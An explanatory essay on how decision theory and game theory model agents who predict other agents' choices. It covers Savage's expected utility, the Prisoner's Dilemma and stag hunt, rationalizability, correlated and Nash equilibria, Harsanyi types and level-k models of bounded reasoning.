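# How decision theories describe agents that model other agents' decisions

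## What does it mean for one agent to model another's decision?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit, or ought to fit, its beliefs and values. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, though economists also apply the theory to families, firms and nations. Much of what happens to an agent depends on what other agents decide, and game theory is the part of decision theory that deals with such cases.

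Its most famous case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the story behind the name, two prisoners each choose between staying silent and confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* labels these moves "cooperate" and "defect", names the players Row and Column, and defines the game by four payoffs: a reward for each if both cooperate, a punishment for each if both defect, a temptation for a lone defector and a "sucker" payoff for a lone cooperator. Set these at 3, 1, 4 and 0 and the game looks like this, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

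| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row chooses only the row. If it cooperates, it gets 3 or 0, and if it defects, it gets 4 or 1. Even if Row knows the rules perfectly and knows exactly what it wants, it can't tell which payoff it will get without some belief about what Column will do.

Row can choose to defect without thinking about Column, because Row's payoff is 1 higher from defecting than from cooperating whichever move Column makes. But Row still needs a prediction of Column's move to know what payoff to expect. If there were a fee of 2 to enter the game, Row would have to decide whether to expect 4 or 1. With different payoffs, Row would also need a prediction to choose its move. If defecting against a cooperator gave Row 2 instead of 4, Row would do best to cooperate with a cooperator (3 against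 2) and defect against a defector (1 against 0), so it couldn't choose without some opinion about Column.

### States, acts and consequences

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is subjective expected utility (SEU) theory. In this theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest average utility across the possible states, weighted by the agent's own probabilities for those states. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its classic form and vocabulary. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), a *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, a *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person, and an *act* is a function that attaches a consequence to each state. Two acts with the same consequences in every state therefore count as one act.

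Savage's own example is a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth is still unbroken. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. The two possible states are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, assigns numbers to the two more appealing acts. The *probability* of a state measures how confident the cook is that it is the actual one. Here the cook is 80% confident that the egg is good. The *utility* of a consequence measures how much the cook wants it.

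| | Egg good (0.8) | Egg rotten (0.2) | SEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Break into the bowl** | six eggs, one dish to wash: 5 | no food, one dish: −2 | 3.6 |
| **Break into a second dish first** | six eggs, two dishes: 4 | five eggs, two dishes: 3 | 3.8 |

The last column comes from multiplying each utility by the probability of its state and adding up. For breaking the egg into the bowl that is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6. In general, for an act *f* that yields the consequence *f*(*s*) in state *s*:

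$$SEU(f)=\sum_{s} P(s)\cdot u(f(s))$$

So the cook should wash the extra dish, but only by a small margin. The slides then add a pizzeria, which is open with probability 0.75, and a pizza worth 2. The cook can now break the egg into the bowl and order a pizza if it turns out rotten. The SEU of this act is 0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × (−2) = 4.2, which is higher than the saucer's. The best act changed because somebody thought of another state of the world and another plan, even though the egg is the same.

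Savage counted a whole plan like this as a single act. He acknowledged that nobody can make a plan that covers every contingency, even for a picnic or a game of chess. People work instead with small worlds that leave out most distinctions, and Savage could offer no complete rule for choosing them. This difficulty matters more when another agent is involved, because someone has to decide how much of that agent's thinking to include in the states.

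### Where the numbers come from

The formula averages utilities, so it needs more than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma treats payoffs only as ranks, which is enough for the shortcut above but not for averages. As the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, a fifty-fifty chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of a fifty-fifty chance of 0 or 5. But if the numbers show only which outcomes are better, the 5 can be replaced with a 10 without changing the ranking, and the second gamble then has the higher average.

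Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to fix the distances between utilities. The utility of an intermediate consequence is set by how likely the best consequence must be, in a lottery between the best and the worst, for the agent to be indifferent between the lottery and the intermediate consequence. In the game, Row's 3 for mutual cooperation means that Row is indifferent between mutual cooperation for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of being the lone defector and a 1/4 chance of being the lone cooperator, since 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3. The zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary, so Row's 3 and Column's 3 need not be equal amounts of anything, and adding them to get a total of 6 requires a further assumption.

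Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage got those out of preferences as well. The idea is simple enough: if an agent would rather stake a prize on heads than stake the same prize on tails, then it presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage's representation theorem turns this into a general result. It starts from nothing but the agent's preferences among acts, and asks them to obey six axioms:

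- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences never run in a circle.
- When two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states play no part in the comparison between the acts. (This is the sure-thing principle.)
- A consequence the agent likes better than another stays better whichever state it comes in.
- The size of the prize doesn't affect which event the agent would rather bet on.
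- The agent is not indifferent between everything.
- States divide so finely that adding even a terrible consequence to an act, on a small enough event, leaves a strict preference standing.

If the agent's preferences obey all six axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher SEU. The agent acts *as if* it maximised SEU, but it need not calculate anything. Whether the derived probabilities and utilities match its actual beliefs and desires is a separate question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge.

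The theorem assumes that the agent's choice doesn't change the probabilities of the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory argues that the sure-thing principle is reasonable only under this condition. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use "I live to ninety" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. The smoker has to divide up the possibilities another way, such as by how his or her body reacts to tobacco. The cook doesn't have this problem, because what the cook does next doesn't affect whether the egg is rotten.

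### Four descriptions of the other player

Unlike an object such as an egg, Column may be thinking about Row and about what Row thinks of Column. Row can describe such an agent in at least four ways.

Row can treat Column's move as an uncertain event, without considering the reasons behind it. If Column has cooperated in half its past games, Row might put the probability of cooperation at 0.5, in which case cooperating has an SEU of 1.5 and defecting 2.5. Or Row can treat Column as a maximiser with its own beliefs and utilities, and work out which move is best for Column. In this game that is defection, since Column's payoff from defecting is also higher by 1 whatever Row does. Savage called his postulates, read as psychology, "a crude and shallow empirical theory", and added that all of us use parts of it to predict other people.

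Row can also treat Column as a reasoner like itself. If Column weighs the same considerations and will reach the same conclusion, then Row's conclusion is evidence of Column's, and Row may come to think that only the two matching outcomes, 3 each or 1 each, are possible.

The remaining option is for Row to follow Column's judgement, perhaps because Column has played a hundred times and Row never has. Row then lets Column's judgement settle what Row believes or does, and stops trying to predict Column from the outside. The literature calls this deference. Row now most needs to know what Column is good at judging, rather than what Column wants.

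An event and a maximiser both fit fairly easily into Savage's scheme, but a like-minded reasoner fits less well. The scheme treats Column's move as a state, and if Row's choice is a clue to that move, the state may not be independent of the act. Savage himself raised another problem in a footnote about pure mathematics. His ideal person is perfectly logical, and so can't be uncertain about anything that calculation would settle, such as a distant digit of pi. If Column's move follows by calculation from facts Row already has, an ideal Row should already know the move and has nothing left to assign a probability to. Real players are not in that position, which suggests that modelling another reasoner requires a kind of uncertainty that Savage's theory leaves out.

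### Advising, designing, describing

The best description depends partly on what it is for. People use decision theories to advise agents, design them, and describe existing ones.

An adviser takes an agent's situation, beliefs and wants as they are and recommends what to do next. A designer settles how an agent will choose before any situation arises, and is responsible for how well that way of choosing performs wherever the agent ends up. The adviser and the designer can favour different choices. If Column can find out how Row works before moving, the decision of Row's designer also affects Column's move, while an adviser who arrives later has to take Column as it is. Someone describing an agent has a different aim, which is to find the beliefs and desires that make sense of its behaviour.

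Philosophers usually divide the uses of decision theory a little differently. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, separates an action-guiding use, a normative use (judging from outside whether someone acted rationally) and an interpretive use. Buchak (2009) gives much the same list in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, which is about whether one theory can serve all three purposes. There is good reason to doubt that one can. Thoma notes that expected utility theory could be the right standard of rational action and yet a bad guide to it, if most people estimate expected utilities poorly and do better with rules of thumb. A designer in that situation might build an agent that follows rules of thumb, and use SEU only to check how well the agent does.

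As a description of people, SEU theory has a well-known failure. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais asked people to compare lotteries much like the following, in which somebody draws one ticket out of a hundred:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| **L2** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| **L3** | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| **L4** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

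Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they would hate to miss a guaranteed $2,400, and also prefer L3 to L4. No utilities fit both preferences. L1 and L2 pay the same on the last 66 tickets, so a preference for L2 means that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500) + 0.01 × *u*($0). L3 and L4 also pay the same on the last 66 tickets, so a preference for L3 means that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is less than that sum.

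Theorists dispute how much this matters for the other uses. Savage regarded such departures much like slips in logic. He thought bad predictions did little damage, because he wanted the postulates mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, replied that the case for the postulates as norms itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, finds a problem for advice as well. On the standard theory, an agent with any irrational preference has no probabilities, so an adviser who needs the agent's probabilities has none to use. That objection is strongest against theorists who think probabilities are only a convenient summary of preferences. Anyone who takes beliefs to be real psychological states can still ascribe them to an agent whose preferences are irrational.

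An agent that interacts with other agents has to use decision theory both to choose its own move and to describe how the others choose theirs. The same theory may not be right for both uses. If Row predicts Column's move by asking what a perfectly rational player would do, Row assumes that it is. Some disputes about what an agent should do, such as whether it should stick to plans it made before it learned what situation it was in, also depend on whether the theory is meant to advise the agent or to describe it.

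Suppose the cook can't tell whether the sixth egg is good, hands it to a neighbour who keeps hens, and does whatever she recommends. We can describe the cook as a maximiser who assigns a high probability to the neighbour's being right and finds that taking her advice has the highest subjective expected utility (SEU). We can just as easily say that the cook followed the neighbour and that a theorist added the probabilities afterwards. Both descriptions fit everything the cook did, so the cook's behaviour doesn't settle whether an agent among other agents is better described by what it maximises or by whom it follows.

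## Can expected utility theory treat another person's choice as one more uncertain event?

The simplest way for Row to describe Column's move is as an uncertain event. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) proposed that a player should assign a probability to each move the opponent might make, just as it would to rain, and then pick the act with the highest SEU. Game theorists since von Neumann and Morgenstern had mostly looked for "solution concepts", rules that pick out the rational outcome of a game from its payoffs. Kadane and Larkey thought this search blurred the difference between how players should choose and how they do choose. On their approach, it makes little difference how many players a game has or whether one player's gain is another's loss. It matters more whether the players meet once or many times, presumably because past moves are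 evidence about the next one.

Row will also have opinions about what Column believes, and about what Column thinks Row believes. Pacuit's *Varieties of strategic reasoning in games* quotes Kadane and Larkey's answer that, in a one-off game, Row can average over all of these opinions to get a single probability for each of Column's choices. Suppose Row thinks there is a 70% chance that Column is trusting and will cooperate with probability 0.8, and a 30% chance that Column is wary and will cooperate with probability 0.1. Row's probability that Column cooperates is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, and Row needs no other fact about Column's mind to choose.

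Suppose Row gets 2 instead of 4 for defecting against a cooperator in the example game, and Column's payoffs are unchanged. If Row assigns a probability of 0.59 to Column cooperating, cooperating has an SEU of 0.59 × 3 = 1.77 and defecting has an SEU of 0.59 × 2 + 0.41 × 1 = 1.59, so Row cooperates. But Column still gets 1 more from defecting whatever Row does. If Row knows Column's payoffs and knows that Column is rational, Row should expect Column to defect, and should defect too, getting 1 instead of 0.

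Harsanyi (1982), in a comment also titled *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that Kadane and Larkey throw away the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when players don't expect complete rationality, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations. Kadane and Larkey could accept much of this, since their proposal lets Row use Column's rationality as evidence. In the game above, that evidence is enough to determine what Column will do, but in some simple games it doesn't rule out any of Column's options.

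### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide, out of sight of the other, whether to go after a stag or a hare. It takes both of them to bring down a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If *p* is Row's probability that Column hunts stag, then hunting stag has an SEU of 4*p* and hunting hare has an SEU of 3. Stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 3/4. The same goes for Column.

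If the hunters have common knowledge of rationality, both maximise SEU, both know this, both know that both know it, and so on. Row can then reason that Column will hunt stag because Column expects Row to hunt stag, because Column thinks Row expects Column to hunt stag, and so on. Each step is a rational response to the next, but the same reasoning is equally consistent for hares. Both hunters prefer the stag, but that doesn't help a hunter who thinks the other is 30% likely to give up on it, since the expected payoff from hunting stag is then 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, less than the 3 from hunting hare. The shared preference also doesn't help a hunter who merely thinks the other might suspect it of giving up.

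### Rationalizability

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what common knowledge of rationality implies if players may otherwise believe whatever they like. Their answer is that players will make only *rationalizable* choices, which are the ones that survive this procedure:

1. For each player, delete every choice that isn't best under any probabilities for the other players' choices.
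2. Do the same in the smaller game that remains, using only probabilities for the choices still in it.
3. Stop when a round deletes nothing.

In the game where Row gets 2 for defecting against a cooperator, round one deletes Column's cooperation because it is never best. Row's cooperation survives that round because it is best if Row thinks Column is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Round two deletes it, since Column now has only defection left. Round one assumes only that Column is rational, while round two also assumes that Row knows this. Longer games can require another layer of knowledge for each round, so predictions depend heavily on how many layers people manage in practice. In the stag hunt, the procedure deletes nothing because stag and hare are each best under some probabilities.

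Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, explains rationalizability as an endless chain of beliefs, each of which makes the next one reasonable, and asks why anyone would hold those beliefs. He compares a player with a meteorologist who forecasts rain in Norwich ten days ahead. Other experts may disagree with the forecast, but the meteorologist can explain how she reached it using records and a theory. A player who has only the payoffs and common knowledge of rationality has no comparable way to reach a probability. Sugden concludes that in many games common knowledge of rationality is an incoherent assumption, since it requires players to have probabilities but gives them no way to form any. That seems too strong, because players can get probabilities from habit or experience without contradicting the assumption. But he is right that they can't deduce those probabilities from each other's rationality.

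Sugden finds a related gap in games where players move in turn. In one such game, player A can stop immediately, which gives each player 0, or pass. If A passes, player B can stop, which gives A −1 and B 10, or pass back. A can then stop, which gives each player 9, or pass a last time, which gives A 8 and B 19. A rational A would stop at the last step, because 9 is more than 8. B would foresee this and stop one step earlier, because 10 is more than 9. So A should stop immediately, because 0 is more than −1.

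To compare stopping with passing, though, A has to predict how B would react to a pass, which B never expects from a rational A. B might decide that A isn't rational. If B then thought A more than 10% likely to pass again at the end, B would do better to pass, and A would have gained by passing instead of stopping. Assumptions about how rational players behave don't determine how likely an irrational player is to make any particular move.

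### States that depend on acts

The smoker could not use "I live to ninety" as a state because of a condition called act-state independence, which requires a state to have the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. Another person's choice can also violate this condition.

Suppose Column sets out after Row, sees Row's tracks, and usually follows them. Column hunts stag with probability 0.9 if Row does and 0.1 if Row hunts hare, so no single probability fits both of Row's options. If Row uses 0.5 for both, the expected payoff is 2 for stag and 3 for hare, but hunting stag would average 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

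Row can repair this by redefining the states as the kinds of hunter Column might be: one who follows the tracks (probability 0.8), one who hunts stag regardless (0.1) and one who hunts hare regardless (0.1). Row's act doesn't affect which kind Column is. Hunting stag yields 4 in the first two states and 0 in the last, for an SEU of 3.6, while hunting hare yields 3 in all of them.

The original stag hunt has no tracks. Neither hunter sees the other, so Row's act can't influence Column's. But Column is trying to predict Row, and if Column is any good at it, the prediction will draw on the same facts that Row is deliberating about, such as the payoffs and Row's opinion of Column. Row wants a probability for Column's move so that it can work out what to do. That probability depends on what Column expects Row to do, which depends on what it makes sense for Row to do, which is the question Row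 started with. The cook never had this trouble with the egg. (Whether Row's own choice could also count as evidence about Column's is a separate matter, on which causal and evidential decision theorists disagree.)

### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, dealt with the circle by giving up Savage's separation between states and acts. In his model a state describes everything that any player might be uncertain about, and this includes what every player does. He assumes the following:

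- There are finitely many states, and all the players start from the same probabilities for them. This is the *common prior*.
- Each player then gets some information, which lets it tell some states apart but not others. The information always includes the player's own action.
- In every state, every player's action maximises its expected payoff given its information.

Since the players are rational in every state, their rationality is common knowledge. Aumann proves that the probabilities of the combinations of actions then form a *correlated equilibrium*. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everybody knows and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. The theorem doesn't require an actual mediator. Each player picks a definite action rather than randomizing,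 and the probabilities represent the other players' uncertainty about that action.

The proof takes less than a dozen lines. Across all the states in which a player has the same information, the player's action does at least as well on average as any other action would. Averaging this inequality over all such groups of states, weighted by their probabilities, gives the condition in the definition.

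In the stag hunt, a hunter told to hunt stag must be at least 75% confident that the other was told the same, and a hunter told to hunt hare must be at most 75% confident that the other was told to hunt stag. Both conditions hold if the instructions send both hunters after stag 60% of the time, both after hare 20% of the time, and each after stag alone 10% of the time. When Row is told to hunt stag, Row is then 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, confident that the other hunter was too.

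The conditions limit how often the hunters can fail to coordinate. Suppose each hunter goes after the stag alone with probability *x*. Then both must hunt stag with probability at least 3*x*, and both must hunt hare with probability at least *x*/3. The total can't exceed 1, so *x* is at most 3/16, and the hunters fail to coordinate at most 3/8 of the time. (The limit is lower if one hunter goes after the stag alone more often than the other.) Rationalizability sets no such limit, because Row could always hunt stag and Column could always hunt hare, with each sure that the other was about to make the same choice. Aumann's assumptions still don't favour stags over hares, since it is a correlated equilibrium for both hunters to always hunt stag, and also for both to always hunt hare.

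A player's own action is part of the state in Aumann's model. Aumann says the players still choose freely, because the model takes the viewpoint of an outside observer who doesn't know what they will choose. A player predicts what the others will do from the information that led to its own choice, not from the choice itself. The model therefore describes which beliefs and actions are consistent with each other, and it is of little help to a Row who has no beliefs yet and wants to know how to form them.

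The common prior is also a strong assumption. Aumann defends it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Savage thought that two reasonable people with the same evidence could disagree. Sugden objects that Aumann's argument is insufficient, because reason could permit people with the same evidence to disagree even if it doesn't require them to. Ruling that out would take a form of valid reasoning that leads from any given evidence to a single set of beliefs, and nobody has shown that one exists.

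Without a common prior, the theorem still holds in a weaker form, in which each player has its own probabilities for the states. Aumann shows that this form rules out little. In one of his examples, a zero-sum game, careful play gives the row player 1 and the column player −1, but two rational players with different priors can each expect to win 3 from the other. Aumann criticised Kadane and Larkey for ignoring that a rational player must consider how others reason about it. Yet in his own model, many of the conclusions about play come from the common prior rather than from the players' rationality.

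### Nash equilibrium

Economists more often use a narrower concept, the Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is best given the others' strategies. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) asked what players would have to know about each other to be in one. If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their choices are a Nash equilibrium almost by definition. Players rarely know that much, so Aumann and Brandenburger looked instead at each player's *conjecture*, its probabilities for what the others will do.

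If two players, Row and Column, each know both players' payoffs, know that both are rational, and know the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. "Know" here means "assign probability 1 to", and a player's conjecture is the set of probabilities they assign to the other's moves. Column's conjecture takes the place of Row's strategy in the equilibrium, and Row's conjecture takes the place of Column's. Game theorists traditionally thought that a player carries out a strategy with probabilities in it by randomising, but on this reading the probabilities are the other player's beliefs and nobody randomises.

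The stag hunt shows why the result holds. Suppose each hunter thinks the other is 60% likely to hunt stag, and each knows that the other thinks so. Column can then work out that hare is Row's best choice, since the expected payoff from stag is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and hare pays 3. Column also knows that Row is rational, so Column can't think Row is 60% likely to hunt stag. Only three pairs of conjectures avoid this contradiction. Both hunters can be certain the other will hunt stag, both can be certain the other will hunt hare, or both can put the probability of stag at exactly 3/4, where the two choices are equally good and a rational hunter might make either. These are the game's three Nash equilibria. The players don't need common knowledge or a common prior.

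For games with three or more players, the theorem needs both a common prior and common knowledge of the players' conjectures. It also assumes that each player knows everyone's payoffs and knows that everyone is rational. The prior must give positive probability to the players having all of this knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger prove from these assumptions that any two players have the same conjecture about a third, and that these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

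Agreement between the players' conjectures wouldn't be enough for a Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, Rowena chooses up or down, Colin left or right, and Matt west or east. Everybody knows that each player's two options look equally likely to the other two. But Rowena goes up when she is sure that Colin and Matt will choose either left and west or right and east, because up pays off in both cases. If Colin and Matt were choosing independently, she would do better to go down. So the three fifty-fifty conjectures are not a Nash equilibrium, even though the players have a common prior and common knowledge of rationality. Two other examples show that the result can also fail when the players know each other's conjectures but don't have common knowledge of them, or when they lack a common prior.

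It is unclear how anyone would know another person's probabilities. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest the case of a car buyer who has seen the statistics that a salesman uses to predict how customers bargain, though they are cautious about the example. Common knowledge of conjectures among three or more players is much harder to achieve. Even with two players, knowledge of conjectures narrows the stag hunt to three possibilities but doesn't explain how the hunters arrive at one of them.

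### Do Savage's axioms apply to games?

All of these results assume that players have probabilities for each other's moves. Savage derived probabilities from preferences that obey his axioms. Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, argued that this derivation fails in games. He proved that two of the less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with some elementary principles of game theory. He attributed the conflict to the framework of states and acts itself.

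As Hammond explains in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, finding out which of two acts an agent prefers requires imagining a choice between just those two. This is a difficulty in games because changing Row's options can change what Column does, whereas changing the cook's options doesn't affect the egg. If Row can't hunt hare and Column knows it, Column will certainly hunt stag, so we can't infer from Row's behaviour in that situation what Row expected of Column in the original game. Savage's theory also requires preferences among some very odd acts because, as Sugden points out, any assignment of consequences to states has to count as an act that the agent could choose. One such act would give Row a payoff of 4 if Column hunts hare and 0 if Column hunts stag, but if Row had that option, Row and Column would be playing a different game.

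Pierpaolo Battigalli suggested a way around this, and Hammond builds on it. Suppose Row has an exact copy who takes no part in the hunt and only bets on what Column will do. The copy's options can vary as much as Savage's theory requires without affecting anyone else, so Column has no reason to behave differently. We can then infer the copy's probabilities from its bets. Because the copy is exact, Row must have the same probabilities, and Hammond argues that Row will maximise SEU with them.

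The argument works only if the copy gives a positive probability to every move that is at all possible, and Hammond suggests that this should include at least every rationalizable move. A hunter could then never be certain that the other will hunt stag, as both do in the game's best equilibrium, although the hunter could be arbitrarily close to certain. The copy is also betting on moves that its own choice neither influences nor reveals. Its probabilities apply to Row only if Row's choice also neither influences nor reveals the opponent's move, which is doubtful when the opponent is good at predicting Row.

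In *Decisions in games*, Mariotti (1997) still doubts that Savage's axioms, or the related ones that Hammond uses, can justify probabilities for other players' moves, and thinks that other foundations for game theory are at least as convincing. He also thinks that game theorists who use such probabilities should prefer the simpler versions of the approach. One can still assume that Row has a probability for Column's move and see what follows, as Kadane and Larkey did, but the assumption needs a separate defence because Savage's theorem no longer clearly provides one.

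### Where the beliefs come from

If Row has a probability for Column's move, and Row's own choice doesn't affect that probability, SEU theory can treat the move as it would treat the egg. In the stag hunt, Row can use the theory to work out that the dividing line is a probability of 3/4, and which choice is best on either side of it. Row has to get the probability itself from somewhere else.

Some theorists have tried to derive the probability from the players' own deliberation. Pacuit describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which players start with some probabilities, calculate expected utilities, use the results to revise the probabilities, and repeat until nothing changes. If each hunter starts out thinking the other is 60% likely to hunt stag, hare looks better to both. Each revises towards hare, expects the other to do the same, and they end up hunting hares. If they start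 at 80%, stag looks better (0.8 × 4 = 3.2) and they end up hunting the stag. The outcome therefore depends on the probabilities they start with. Sugden objects that nobody has shown that rational players must deliberate like this, or explained where they get their starting probabilities.

Experience is a more ordinary source of probabilities. A hunter can estimate what a partner will do from fifty earlier hunts together, or from knowing what people in the valley usually do. A newcomer could ask somebody. Aumann, defending the common prior, remarks that one may well ask an expert for probabilities, though it makes no sense to ask what one's tastes should be. If an old hunter tells the newcomer that nine out of ten people there go after the stag, and the newcomer believes it, the stag has an SEU of 3.6. The newcomer can then maximise SEU using a probability that came entirely from the old hunter.

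## How can two agents each contain a model of the other?

The old hunter's figure of nine in ten comes from watching people, so the newcomer can use it without knowing how they think. Without such a record, a player has to predict the other player's move from that player's reasoning, which may include a prediction of the first player's move.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a scene from William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley will think Vizzini thinks about Westley. The scene has the same structure as matching pennies, a game in which two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row gets 1 if the coins match, Column gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. If Column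 expects Row to show heads, Column shows tails. If Row foresees this, Row shows tails too, and if Column foresees that, Column shows heads.

Row's model of Column therefore has to include Column's model of Row, which includes a model of Row's model of Column, and so on without end. Theorists have tried representing this regress with a label, cutting it off after a few steps, letting the players learn from repeated play, and looking for predictions that stay correct once everyone acts on them. These approaches require very different amounts of computing power from the players.

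### Types

In the 1960s Harsanyi found a compact way to represent the whole regress. He gave each player a *type*, which specifies what the player wants and how likely it thinks each of the other player's types is. In the stag hunt, for example, going after the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter is at least 75% likely to do the same. Suppose each hunter is either keen, and goes after the stag, or wary, and goes after a hare.

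| Type | Probability that the other is keen | Probability that the other is wary | SEU of stag | SEU of hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keen** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3 |
| **Wary** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3 |

Each type does what is best given its beliefs. A keen Row is 90% confident that Column will hunt stag. It is also 90% confident that Column is 90% confident that Row will hunt stag, and 10% confident that Column is only 40% confident of it. Looking up the same two rows again gives the next layer. (The numbers also fit a common prior in which both hunters are keen 72% of the time, both are wary 12% of the time, and one is keen and the other wary 16% of the time.) Siniscalchi notes in *Epistemic Game Theory* (2007) that Harsanyi considered the strength of his method to be that it represents beliefs about beliefs as easily as beliefs about payoffs.

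A hunter who has the table needs little computing power, since choosing a move only requires calculating one average per option. But a theorist had to write the table, and it leaves out most of the beliefs a hunter could have. For example, neither type thinks the other hunter is 50% likely to go after the stag. One remedy is a bigger table with a type for every possible belief.

*An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (Brandenburger and Keisler, 2006) shows that this remedy has a limit. It uses a simpler model without probabilities, in which each type of Ann regards some of Bob's types as possible and rules out the rest. Ann *believes* anything that is true of all the types she regards as possible. Her *assumption* is her strongest belief, that Bob is one of those types, which implies all her other beliefs about him.

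Part of the difficulty is that there are more possible assumptions about a player than types to hold them. If Bob has two types, Ann could make three assumptions: that he is the first, that he is the second, or that he might be either. If Ann also has only two types, at least one of these assumptions is missing. Adding types increases the shortfall. With ten types each, there are 1,023 possible assumptions about either player and only ten types to hold them. The same problem arises when the number of types is infinite.

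The counting argument is not very worrying by itself, because in an infinite model most of the missing assumptions are ones that nobody could put into words. Brandenburger and Keisler's main theorem is about the ones people can. If the players can describe each other in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", then every model lacks a type for some assumption that they can state. An informal version uses this sentence:

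> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If Ann does believe that his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is true, so in her view his assumption is right. If she doesn't, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so in her view his assumption is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no type of Ann can have this combination of beliefs.

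A model of two hunters probably doesn't need that belief. But some derivations of game theory's solution concepts require a model that contains every belief the players can express, so theorists who use them have to restrict what the players can express. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that suitable models exist if the players' language can describe beliefs and assumptions but has no "not". Types let a theorist write an endless model in a finite space, but the theorist still has to choose which beliefs to leave out, much as Savage had to choose a small world.

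### Stopping after a few steps

People clearly don't reason through endless layers of what others think, and economists often use a guessing game to try to measure how far they get. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others will pick at random expects an average of 50 and should guess about 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way should guess about 22, and repeating the step gives about 15, 10 and 7. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

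In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with 67 people in groups of 15 to 18. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round got 20 German marks (about $13). In the first round, nobody guessed 0. The average guess was about 37, so the best guess would have been about 25. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between. Nagel also ran three sessions with a multiplier of one-half, and almost half the guesses were close to 25 or 12.5, as the same reasoning predicts. In every version of the game, only 6–10% of players went three steps or further.

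A game theorist might also solve the game by deleting bad choices, as in the procedure for rationalizability. Two-thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so nobody needs to guess higher than that. If nobody does, nobody needs to guess higher than 44, and so on down to 0. People who reasoned this way but stopped early would tend to guess 67, 44 or 30. Only 6% of Nagel's players guessed 66 or 67, and she concludes that most people don't start from 100. They seem to imagine a crowd of ordinary guessers and respond to it.

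The guesses fell quickly with practice. The median in each of the four sessions was between 28 and 35 in the first round, and between 3 and 10 in the last. The players did not seem to have learned to reason more deeply, because when Nagel measured depth from the previous round's average, the most common depth was still two steps. She thinks a simpler rule explains the change better, in which players who guessed too high adjust downwards and players who guessed too low adjust upwards.

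Models of this behaviour start with a player who doesn't think about the others and picks at random. In a *level-k* model, a level-1 player makes the best reply to such players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. Everyone thinks that everyone else is exactly one level below. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed this assumption. In their model, a player who takes *k* steps thinks that the others take anywhere from 0 to *k* − 1 steps, and is right about how common each of those depths is relative to the others. The actual proportion of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number of steps, *τ*:

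$$f(k)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^{k}}{k!}$$

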